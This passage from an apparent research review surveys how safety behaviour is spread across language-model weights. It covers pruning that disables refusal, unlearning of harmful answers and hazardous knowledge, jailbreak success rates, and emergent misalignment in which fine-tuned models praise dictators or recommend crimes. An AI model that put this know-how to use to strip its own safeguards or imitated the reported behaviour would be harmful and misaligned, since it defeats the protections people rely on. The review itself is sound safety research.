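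Such an experiment could start several training runs from one base checkpoint and give each the same number of steps. One run would use preference pairs that include harmful requests, and another would replace those pairs with harmless ones. A third would continue supervised fine-tuning, with refusals included. If only the first run produced separable weights once refusal was disabled, safety-related preference training would be the likely cause. If all three did, more training of any kind would be enough.

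Training the model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as gardening, could test whether the common core is specific to harm or covers anything the model has learned to refuse.

The trade-off curves also don't show whether malware and hate speech use the same weights. They come from a mixture of harmful requests and show only whether harmful answers can be separated from trivia. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between categories only in three chat models. A base model might already have a common core for all harmful answers that is too entangled with ordinary writing to prune. In that case, alignment training made the core removable but didn't create it. Transfer tests on the Olmo checkpoints could show whether the core exists before alignment training.

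### An earlier search, for refusal

The pruning method comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on the later study. They were looking for the weights responsible for refusal in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored every weight on the models' own refusals of harmful requests and again on ordinary instructions, then pruned the weights that ranked high only for refusals.

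With less than 3 per cent of its weights removed, the 7-billion-parameter model refused almost no harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six language benchmarks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. When Wei and colleagues pruned the top refusal weights without protecting those important for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing therefore seem to matter for ordinary tasks too.

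Wei and colleagues used the size of each score and ignored its sign, so their sets can include weights that work against refusal as well as weights that support it. This may be one reason their sets are so much larger than those of Orgad and colleagues.

They also found that fine-tuning can undo refusal without changing the weights most important for it. Fine-tuning the smaller model on 50 harmless examples made it comply with 91 per cent of harmful requests. When they froze the 48 per cent of weights most important for refusal, the figure was still 91 per cent.

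### Ten datasets and ten sets of weights

If a model has a fixed set of safety weights, a search should find roughly the same set whichever harmful prompts it uses. Li and colleagues tested this with four published methods. Wei and colleagues' method scores individual weights using either of two rules, SNIP and Wanda. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. NLSR works on LoRA weights, small add-on matrices that people often train in place of the full model. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers, but Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce its results.

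For each of the other three methods, they used the original dataset and nine new samples of the same size, all containing a mixture of harms. They then computed a single IoU for all ten sets, before and after removing the weights that also ranked high for ordinary instructions:

| Method | IoU of all ten sets | After removing ordinary weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
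| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, two models | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region, and that such a region may not exist.

Their results also suggest that the sets found by SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron are unstable because they depend a good deal on who compiled the prompts. For these three methods, the nine new samples all came from one source and the original dataset from another. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding a ninth sample from the common source lowered the IoU by only 3.3 per cent, while adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7 per cent. SNIP and Wanda showed the same pattern. This fits the weaker results that Orgad and colleagues had when they found weights with AdvBench and tested them on HEx-PHI. NLSR's low overlaps need another explanation,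 because all ten of its datasets came from one collection.

Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one category of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, the categories were cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. For SafeNeuron, there were 12 categories. The more similar two categories were in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model, the more their sets of weights overlapped. The correlation between similarity and overlap was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

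Five categories make only ten pairs, so the higher correlations are imprecise. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B, they could easily be due to chance (p-values of 0.10 to 0.13). Still, their direction is what one would expect if each set combined a common core with some weights that respond to the request's topic.

### How low is an overlap of 0.29?

An IoU for ten sets can look low even when the sets have most of their members in common. Suppose that ten datasets each pick out 100 weights, of which 80 are the same every time and 20 are unique to that dataset. Then:

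> IoU = 80 / (80 + 10 × 20) = 80 / 280 ≈ 0.29

Li and colleagues report this figure for SNIP on Llama-2-7B when each set contains 1 per cent of the weights. A smaller common core could give the same IoU, but it must contain at least 29 per cent of each set, because the union is at least as large as any one set. So between 29 and 80 per cent of the weights in each set are common to all ten.

Chance would produce almost no overlap. Ten random sets, each containing 1 per cent of the weights, have an expected intersection of 0.01¹⁰ of the weights, which is far less than one weight in a model with seven billion. Even the values of 0.14 to 0.37 found after ordinary weights are removed are therefore far above chance. They are "low" only compared with 1, the value that Li and colleagues take as the ideal. A search with a few hundred examples could not be expected to reach 1, because sampling noise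 would make even two samples from the same source differ somewhat.

But above-chance overlap doesn't show that the common weights are related to safety. In the SNIP and Wanda experiments, every prompt was paired with a short refusal, so the answers in all ten datasets used much the same words. Some of the common weights may just help the model write "I'm sorry". The results for Mistral make this more plausible. An earlier version of the Mistral chat model, which Orgad and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety training, had SNIP overlaps of 0.30 to 0.42, almost the same as Llama-2-7B's 0.29 to 0.42. If the overlap came mainly from a safety mechanism, a model with little safety training would probably have less of it. Harmless prompts paired with the same refusals would be a useful control.

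### Directions in weight space

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in weight space instead of individual weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each weight matrix had changed most. A safety subspace would be a small group of these directions that matters for safety and little else.

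Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with one to seven billion parameters, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. From each change in the weights, they kept only the part that lay within the top alignment directions. These directions contained no more of the harmful change than of the mathematical one. In both cases, the part they kept generally raised mathematics accuracy or harmfulness by more than the part in random directions did, though the difference could be small. When they kept three-quarters of the directions in Llama-3.2-1B, for example, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 with the top directions and about 3.55 with random ones.

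In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematics accuracy. They also compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. The overlap was largest between mathematics and harmful fine-tuning, although one might expect it to be largest between harmful fine-tuning and alignment, which affect safety in opposite ways. They conclude that the main directions are simply those in which any change has a large effect.

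Alignment training also teaches a model to act as an assistant, which could account for most of the top directions. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of safety training by training base models only on safe answers to sensitive questions, and got similar results. But this training also teaches a base model how to answer questions, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

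They report the same lack of separation in activations. The directions in which activations varied most were not consistently more similar between two sets of harmful prompts than between harmful prompts and mathematics problems. This doesn't contradict the evidence for harm and refusal directions, because two groups of activations can vary in the same directions and still be completely separated along a single direction that accounts for little of the variation within either group.

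### Where the studies are compatible

Wei et al. and Li et al. looked mainly for weights that support refusal. Orgad et al. looked for weights that support harmful answers, and report that a model can lose either ability and keep the other. An unstable set of refusal weights is therefore weak evidence about whether the same weights produce both malware and hate speech.

The SNIP and Wanda sets are also at least a thousand times as large as those Orgad and colleagues prune, with 1 to 9 per cent of the weights compared with 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent. Li and colleagues measured only how much their sets overlap. They didn't prune the weights found with one dataset and test the model on another, so weights common to the sets could account for most of the effect even if the rest of each set varied.

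Model size also makes the negative result of Ponkshe and colleagues less surprising. Three of their five models are Qwen2.5 models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the range in which Orgad and colleagues found either no separation or one with significant drawbacks. The methods could disagree even in a larger model, because a method that ranks directions by how much a whole matrix changed would easily miss the few weights per matrix that Orgad and colleagues prune.

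### Where they conflict

Researchers disagree about whether directions in weight space can isolate safety. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that defences based on such directions will probably reduce ordinary ability as much as they reduce harm. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this, using a defence built on a safety-sensitive subspace. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, its harmful score was 3.6 per cent with this defence and 14.4 per cent with an earlier one. Its mathematics accuracy was also slightly higher with the newer defence (28 compared with 26 per cent).

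In *AsFT*, the earlier defence, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that changes at right angles to the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model quickly damage safety. This result and the finding that harmful fine-tuning works especially well within the alignment directions could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues use the whole difference as one direction, while the subspaces of Ponkshe and colleagues contain a great many directions, most of them nearly at right angles to that difference. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) also argues that the loss of safety during fine-tuning follows a single, persistent direction set early in training.

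Researchers don't yet know how much the set of harmful-response weights that Orgad and colleagues found depends on the model and how much on AdvBench. Their transfer results are hard to explain without some common core, but the results of Li and colleagues make it likely that another collection of prompts would give a noticeably different set. Nobody has yet run the ten-dataset comparison on harmful answers, or pruned each of the ten sets to see whether they have the same effect. Qwen2.5-7B would be a natural model for this, since Li and colleagues, Ponkshe and colleagues, and Orgad and colleagues have all studied it.

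## Unlearning: which harms disappear together

Unlearning, unlike pruning, trains a finished model until it loses some specific knowledge or behaviour. Because the training may change any of the model's weights, unlearning is a poor tool for locating the parts that two harms share, but it can show which harms disappear together.

Researchers use unlearning either to stop a model from giving harmful answers on any subject or to remove hazardous knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats these as separate problems. Experiments support this distinction, because unlearning harmful answers has wide effects, while unlearning knowledge mostly affects the subject removed and those close to it.

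### Forgetting some things and keeping the rest

Both kinds of unlearning usually train the model on two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain:

> loss = α × forget loss + retain loss

The number α sets the balance. The simplest forget loss is the log-probability of the unwanted text, so reducing the loss makes that text less likely. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep damaging the model long after the text has become very unlikely. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen3.5. The model's score on hazardous biology questions fell from 83 to 25 per cent, the level of guessing, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell from 82 to 28 per cent.

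Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the new model with the original:

> forget loss = −log σ(−β log(p_new / p_original))

This loss approaches zero as the unwanted text becomes much less likely than it was in the original model, so training changes the model less and less. The constant β controls how quickly this happens.

Other methods act on activations instead of probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction u and trains a few layers with two terms:

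> on text to forget: ‖new activation − c·u‖²
>
> on text to retain: ‖new activation − original activation‖²

The later layers then receive something close to a fixed noise vector of length c when the model processes the unwanted text. A similar method, Circuit Breaker, turns the activations for harmful answers at right angles to the original ones.

### A hundred harmful questions

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how far the unlearning of harmful answers spreads. They trained models to unlearn the answers to a random 100 of 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and tested the models on the other 100. The training data also included 1,000 harmless conversations but no jailbreaks. Their own method, Safe Unlearning, combines a loss like NPO's with a retain term and a term that trains the model to refuse the 100 training requests.

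The first number in each cell is the percentage of unseen harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, averaged over ten hand-written jailbreaks. The second is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that it refused:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 67.8 / 4.0 | 74.2 / 2.8 |
| With refusals of the 100 questions | 54.3 / 4.4 | 27.3 / 5.6 |
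| RMU | 0.5 / 11.6 | 14.6 / 2.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9 / 5.2 | 7.4 / 10.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 / 29.6 | 1.7 / 7.2 |

Safe Unlearning also brought the figure below 1 per cent in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A stronger tendency to refuse could explain some of this, especially in Llama, which refused 30 per cent of the harmless questions after Safe Unlearning. But it can't easily explain all of it, because training on refusals alone had much less effect, and RMU made Mistral far less harmful without making it refuse more harmless questions.

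However, the experiment doesn't test whether unlearning spreads from theft to bomb-making, the example in the paper's title. A random half of HarmBench will contain many of the same kinds of harm as the other half, so the results show that unlearning spreads to new questions but don't establish that it spreads to new categories. The single-category pruning experiments of Orgad and colleagues are better evidence for spread across categories.

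### Why the effect spreads

One of the two explanations Zhang and colleagues offer is that the model represents harmful answers similarly, so a change to some of them also affects the others. On a two-dimensional map of Llama's last-layer activations, harmful answers formed a cluster apart from harmless ones. This is weak evidence, because the harmless answers were to different questions and the clusters may partly reflect subject or style.

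The other explanation is that harmful answers reuse the same steps and phrases. For example, an answer in the training half about buying a handgun illegally mentions a false identity, and so does an answer about getting past airport security, which wasn't in that half. After unlearning, the probability that Llama would mention a false identity at that point in the airport answer fell from 0.15 to less than one in a million.

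Llama could still produce such phrases after unlearning. For one unseen harmful request, the probability of opening the answer with "Here" fell from 0.23 to almost zero, but for a question about business etiquette in Japan it fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. The model must therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the unlearning seems to take effect only when it recognizes a request as harmful.

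Zhang and colleagues say the models lost harmful knowledge, a term they use broadly enough to include a racist joke. As evidence, they report that Llama's perplexity on harmful answers to unseen questions rose from 1.7 to about 590,000. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, and the higher figure means that Llama typically gave each token a probability of about one in 590,000. But, as with the pruning scores, a stronger tendency to refuse could produce the same result, even if the model retained all the facts. In one of their examples, the unlearned Llama mostly repeated that it couldn't help.

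Their test of related harmless knowledge suggests that the models kept many of the facts. They wrote 100 innocent questions on the same subjects as the unlearned answers, such as how a cash machine works, where the unlearned answer explained how to steal card details from one. Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97 per cent of them and Mistral to 99 per cent. The questions are easy, though, so the test would miss any loss of more specialised facts.

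### Where the spread stopped

Unlearning worked less well against an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. After Safe Unlearning, the attack still succeeded on 15 per cent of unseen requests with Llama and 26 per cent with Mistral. Many of the failures were open-ended writing tasks, such as an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to dispersed knowledge. Two dishonest articles can use entirely different arguments, so unlearning one need not affect the other, whereas two answers about building a bomb will share materials and steps.

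They also attacked the unlearned Llama with 15 questions from each of the 16 risk categories in AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. The failures they discuss come from seven categories:

- In discrimination and bias, child harm, and hate and toxicity, the harm was often implicit, as in a request to sort people's profiles by nationality.
- In operational misuse, violence and extremism, privacy, and sexual content, it often depended on context or policy. A chemical sprayer, for example, can be a farm tool or a weapon.

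With only 15 questions per category, one answer changes the rate by almost seven percentage points, so the categories can't be ranked reliably. It may still matter that hate speech and privacy violation appear here, since Maruyama and Pace found those two categories furthest from the general harm direction in Olmo. But pruning malware weights reduced hate speech in Orgad and colleagues' tests. The AIR-Bench failures may therefore come less from the category than from the model failing to detect that some requests are harmful.

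Training on more examples doesn't guarantee that unlearning will spread further. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, trained four Llama and OLMo models with one to seven billion parameters to forget 40,000 harmful examples while retaining medical skills. Harmful answers to two other sets of questions fell to zero. When the researchers put the same questions inside unfamiliar jailbreaks, the models still answered 21 to 42 per cent of them harmfully, compared with 39 to 60 per cent after medical training alone. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the rate fell only from about 46 to 42 per cent.

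Zhang and colleagues got much better results with 1/400 as many harmful examples, so the results depend heavily on the method and model. Sasaki and colleagues used the simple log-probability loss, which may affect the answer to a familiar kind of request but not the same answer when an unusual prompt leads to it. How far unlearning spreads is therefore only a rough guide to how much different harms share.

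### Forgetting biology

Much of the work on hazardous knowledge uses the questions and training texts from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions are multiple-choice, with four options each, and cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The paper also introduced CUT, which became RMU. CUT moved activations away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice, whereas RMU uses a random direction.

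When Zephyr-7B was made to unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, its biology score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and its cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent. Chemistry was not a target, and its score fell only from 44.2 to 40.5 per cent. This suggests that chemical knowledge is largely separate. The experiment can't show whether unlearning biology alone would affect cybersecurity, because the model unlearned both.

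*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports results for Zephyr models that unlearned only one of the two. One group used NPO. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trained the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. The scores are easier to compare as a share of the model's accuracy above chance:

> share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

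With the WMDP developers' figures for the original Zephyr as the scores before unlearning, the percentages lost are:

| Subject unlearned | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | CUT | 89 | 101 | 19 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | NPO | 9 | 60 | 16 | 10 |
| Cybersecurity | DPO | 21 | 51 | 14 | 11 |
| Biology | NPO | 88 | 34 | 38 | 19 |
| Biology | DPO | 94 | 53 | 81 | 28 |

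(The 101 means that the score ended slightly below chance.)

The MMLU column gives a rough measure of general damage. After the model unlearned cybersecurity with NPO, its biology and chemistry scores fell about as much as its MMLU score, so there is little sign that the hazardous domains share anything specific to them. Unlearning biology had wider effects. With DPO, it lowered the cybersecurity score about as much as unlearning cybersecurity did, and it eliminated most of the chemistry score.

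DPO rewards refusing, so it may have taught Zephyr to avoid hazardous questions in general instead of removing facts about each subject. That would fit how widely the effects spread after DPO on biology, but not how narrowly they spread after DPO on cybersecurity. NPO on biology also affected chemistry and cybersecurity more than MMLU, so the domains don't look completely separate.

Part of the asymmetry may come from the training texts. *SHRED* (2026) found that 93 per cent of the correct biology answers in WMDP contain at least one long keyword that also appears in the biology texts. For cybersecurity the figure was only 46 per cent, and many of these matches were coincidental. Unlearning the cybersecurity texts was therefore less likely to remove the knowledge the questions test, or to affect anything related to it.

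### The same method with a different target

*SoSBench* (2025) tests whether a model will help with harmful requests, which multiple-choice scores don't show. The requests span six sciences, and most are for dangerous writing or procedures, with hardly any for isolated facts. After RMU, the share of biology requests that Mixtral answered harmfully fell from 79 to 57 per cent. In chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology, the rate changed by at most three percentage points. Zephyr showed the same pattern, although its biology rate fell only from 93 to 87 per cent.

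The chemistry result is hard to interpret because *SoSBench* lists chemistry among the subjects these models had unlearned, whereas the WMDP developers left it out. The results for the other four sciences are clearer. A model that had lost some of its ability to help with biological harm was as willing as before to help with harmful requests about drugs or physics.

Zhang and colleagues also used RMU, which nearly eliminated Llama's harmful answers to unseen questions. They applied it to harmful answers, while the WMDP approach applies it to text about a hazardous subject. How far unlearning spreads therefore seems to depend more on what the model is made to forget than on the method. But the two experiments used different models, and part of the wider spread may come from the variety of Zhang and colleagues' 100 questions, which covered many kinds of harm.

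### Damage to harmless neighbours

The effects of unlearning hazardous knowledge spread mainly to harmless knowledge of the same subject. In the WMDP experiments, Zephyr kept most of its college biology and computer science after unlearning but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), unlearning hazardous biology with RMU lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score by only about one percentage point, but accuracy on questions close to the boundary of the hazardous material fell from 98 to 47 per cent.

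Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in three recent mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer has many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer, trained the models to use them for hazardous text, and then removed them. They also applied a light version of RMU to the remaining experts. In Qwen3.5, the hazardous biology score fell from 83 to 32 per cent, and MMLU fell from 82 to 77 per cent. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of MMLU's questions, but they accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the MMLU decrease across the three models.

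Putting the added experts back raised Qwen3.5's hazardous biology score from 32 to 81 per cent. A model can therefore keep most of this knowledge in a removable part. The knowledge may not have been separate in the original Qwen3.5, because the training was designed to create the separation.

The activations also suggest a connection between hazardous and harmless biology. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) identified the directions in which Llama's activations varied most on hazardous biology text. In the layer they examined, the top 50 directions also accounted for 36 per cent of the variance on harmless biology text. These directions corresponded to words such as "virus" and "RNA", along with common words such as "the". Content specific to the hazardous text appeared mostly in directions with less variance.

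### Shared willingness and separate facts

These results suggest that different kinds of harmful output depend on the same tendency to answer harmful requests, and perhaps on the same form of answer, while each kind also requires facts that the model stores with its other knowledge of the subject. A guide to credit card fraud and a guide to making a poison might both begin with the same promise of step-by-step help, but the fraud guide also requires facts about banking, and the poison guide requires facts about chemistry.

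If that is right, unlearning harmful answers should leave the facts in place, as Zhang and colleagues' results on harmless questions suggest. Unlearning the facts of one subject should leave the model willing to answer harmful requests about others, as it did in *SoSBench*. Suppressing willingness should also do less damage than removing knowledge, because harmless answers use some of that knowledge.

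Sondej and colleagues provide some evidence for this last prediction. They limited how far unlearning could change Llama's predictions on ordinary text. Within that limit, standard methods suppressed harmful answers about animal abuse as well as their new method did, but had little effect on hazardous biology. Further training easily reversed the suppression that the standard methods achieved. The comparison between the two topics isn't perfectly even, because each harmful answer about animal abuse had a harmless counterpart with the same prompt or context, which made it easier to isolate what had to change.

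A more direct experiment would train a model to unlearn only harmful answers about biology. If willingness to give harmful answers is general, harmful answers about fraud and malware should also become less common, while the model's score on WMDP's biology questions should hardly change. If only the biology answers disappeared, willingness would be less general than it seems, and the breadth of Zhang and colleagues' training set would explain much of their result.

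Much of the evidence for separate facts comes from RMU, which may not remove facts at all. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords, with the appearance of a hazardous concept distorting the model's activations for every token that follows. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) likewise argues that RMU leaves intact the parts of the model that hold the knowledge. If so, a model that fails biology questions after RMU may have learned to detect biology and distort its own activations. Its unchanged answers about pharmacology would then show that it can tell the two subjects apart, but would be much weaker evidence that it stores their facts in different places.

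## Narrow fine-tuning that spreads: is there one misalignment direction?

When a model unlearns some harmful answers, it can lose others too. Conversely, a model fine-tuned to give one kind of bad answer may begin to misbehave, without being asked to, on subjects outside its fine-tuning data. This misbehavior has a shared substrate if every kind of narrow training strengthens the same internal direction, but "emergent misalignment" is a common name for several effects if each kind strengthens a different one.

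### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered that narrow fine-tuning can cause broader misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when they asked it about subjects other than coding. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 that they had registered in advance.

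The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. So the code alone doesn't cause the spread. What supplying it implies about the assistant seems to matter too.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying 99 per cent coherent. Most later experiments use these three datasets.

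Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o generate questions on eight subjects, from law to car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every case, slightly more when the errors were subtle, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect can't just be a loss of refusal training.

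Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer it writes. A score carries far less information than 6,000 worked examples, so they suggest that the training may be using a representation the model already has.

### When an answer counts as misaligned

In most of these studies, a second language model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100:

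> misaligned answer = alignment score below 30 and coherence score of at least 50

The coherence requirement excludes garbled text, which a judge might otherwise mistake for malice, but it still allows clear answers that are completely false.

Misalignment rates from different papers are not comparable because their criteria differ. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of 70. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition of misalignment, under which a stated desire for more power doesn't count unless the answer is also malicious or promotes something illegal or unethical.

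A single rate also hides which behaviours have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Each change is a share of the room there was for the behaviour to get worse:

> shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical rates of misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. On the behaviour where the two models in such a pair differed most, the median difference was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when one model was tested on different samples of the questions. Training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, averaged over the models, but still shifted discrimination by 0.18. These results suggest that narrow training doesn't always move a model along one direction, because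 models that had moved equally far should then misbehave in much the same ways.

Models also differ in how susceptible they are. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for the recent Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the Ministral shift may reflect lost ability. The Qwen shift may be small because of the training method, since fine-tuning changed attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

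### Directions, features and weights that recur

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, made the original case for a single direction. They computed it as the difference between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on its misaligned and its aligned answers. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other. Adding one of these directions to an aligned model made it misbehave, and removing the direction from models fine-tuned on other data made them more aligned. The removal result is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities, because two models can have similar directions without depending on them.

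Wang and colleagues searched for features instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They measured each feature's activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

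The most powerful of these is called the toxic persona feature. In pretraining text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. It also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, so it could be useful for detecting misalignment. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately bad advice.

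The ten features resemble one another more than random features do, but their effects differ. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model. The evidence favours a small family of related features over a single direction in GPT-4o.

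*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

The weights seem to converge as well. Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, report high cosines between the weight changes from different narrow tasks. They also blended pairs of fine-tuned models:

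> blended weights = λ × weights after task A + (1 − λ) × weights after task B

The blended models remained harmful, which suggests that the two tasks made compatible changes. This is weaker evidence than the cosine similarities, because models fine-tuned from the same starting point can often be blended without losing much. Nadaf added together the weight changes from fine-tuning on four subjects, one of them code. The sum increased the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four changes did individually. If all four changes had been the same, their sum should have been at least as effective as each one alone, unless the combined change was too large.

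### Shared attention heads

The convergence seems to extend to some of the components that do the computing, since three attention heads ranked in the top five in all of Haseeb and Tahir's fine-tuned copies. To test how much the top heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir let each copy answer questions freely while they replaced the output of its five top heads with the original model's output:

| Misaligned answers (%) | Medicine | Finance | Sports |
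|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| With its five top heads replaced | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| With five random heads replaced | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The heads contribute to misaligned behaviour, and the answers remained coherent. The medical copy depends less on its heads than the other two copies do on theirs. Its heads also worked worst as substitutes when Haseeb and Tahir swapped the three shared heads between copies.

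The heads carry only part of the change. When Haseeb and Tahir put a copy's five heads into the original model, the activations moved about a fifth of the way towards the fine-tuned state for the medical copy and about half of the way for the finance and sports copies. These figures also come from a search that favoured agreement. All three misalignment directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical copy. Identical text will produce similar directions in three fine-tuned copies of one model even if the copies misbehave for different reasons.

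The paper's results suggest that the models partly share a circuit. The evidence comes from nine test questions and three datasets of very similar form.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on character. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and a speaker's traits tend to go together. Someone who gives reckless advice about brakes is more likely than average to give reckless advice about money. Representing the kind of person who is talking therefore helps a model predict the text.

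Fine-tuning on bad car advice reinforces any change that makes the bad answers more probable. Making a reckless character more active does this for all 6,000 examples at once. The model could instead learn to be reckless about cars and behave well on other topics, but the training data contain no examples from other topics. Learning this narrower behaviour would require an extra condition without improving the fit to the training data.

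Such characters appear in the written reasoning of some models. After OpenAI's o3-mini was rewarded for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

Another possible explanation is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, with no character involved. Orgad and colleagues, who have also tested pruning against emergent misalignment, suggest instead that fine-tuning releases harmful abilities that alignment training had compressed into a few weights.

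### Testing the explanation

If the general solution is easier to learn, a narrow one should be hard to find. Soligo and colleagues (2026) report that the general solution does better on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. They found no run that learned the advice at least as well as another run but behaved much better elsewhere, as a narrow solution would. However, changing the schedule is a mild intervention, and it adds no training pressure to confine the harmful behavior to financial advice.

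Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, removed the need for a change of character by adding an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly requested the unwanted trait. The model then showed less of the trait when the instruction was absent, but only if the instruction's meaning fitted the trait. They argue that the request already makes the bad answers likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to show the trait in general. The result fits the character explanation, but it also fits a simpler one in which the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction.

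Nadaf tested the idea inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any bad training. The model read identical answers after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected who seemed to be speaking, not what they said. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main dimensions of this difference, then derived a shared subspace from them. Removing or adding it had large effects:

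| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning without the shared subspace | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning without a random subspace of the same size | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, shared subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Nadaf fixed the subspace before fine-tuning, so it can't be a by-product of the misalignment. It is therefore better evidence for a pre-existing structure than a direction computed from models that already misbehave.

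However, the model trained without the subspace didn't learn the narrow bad advice either. Its score for following the training data fell from 0.90 to zero. Giving reckless advice on one subject may already be part of the reckless character, as the explanation predicts, or the intervention may have stopped the model from representing any bad character. Nadaf can't separate these possibilities because the same judge's alignment scores determine both results.

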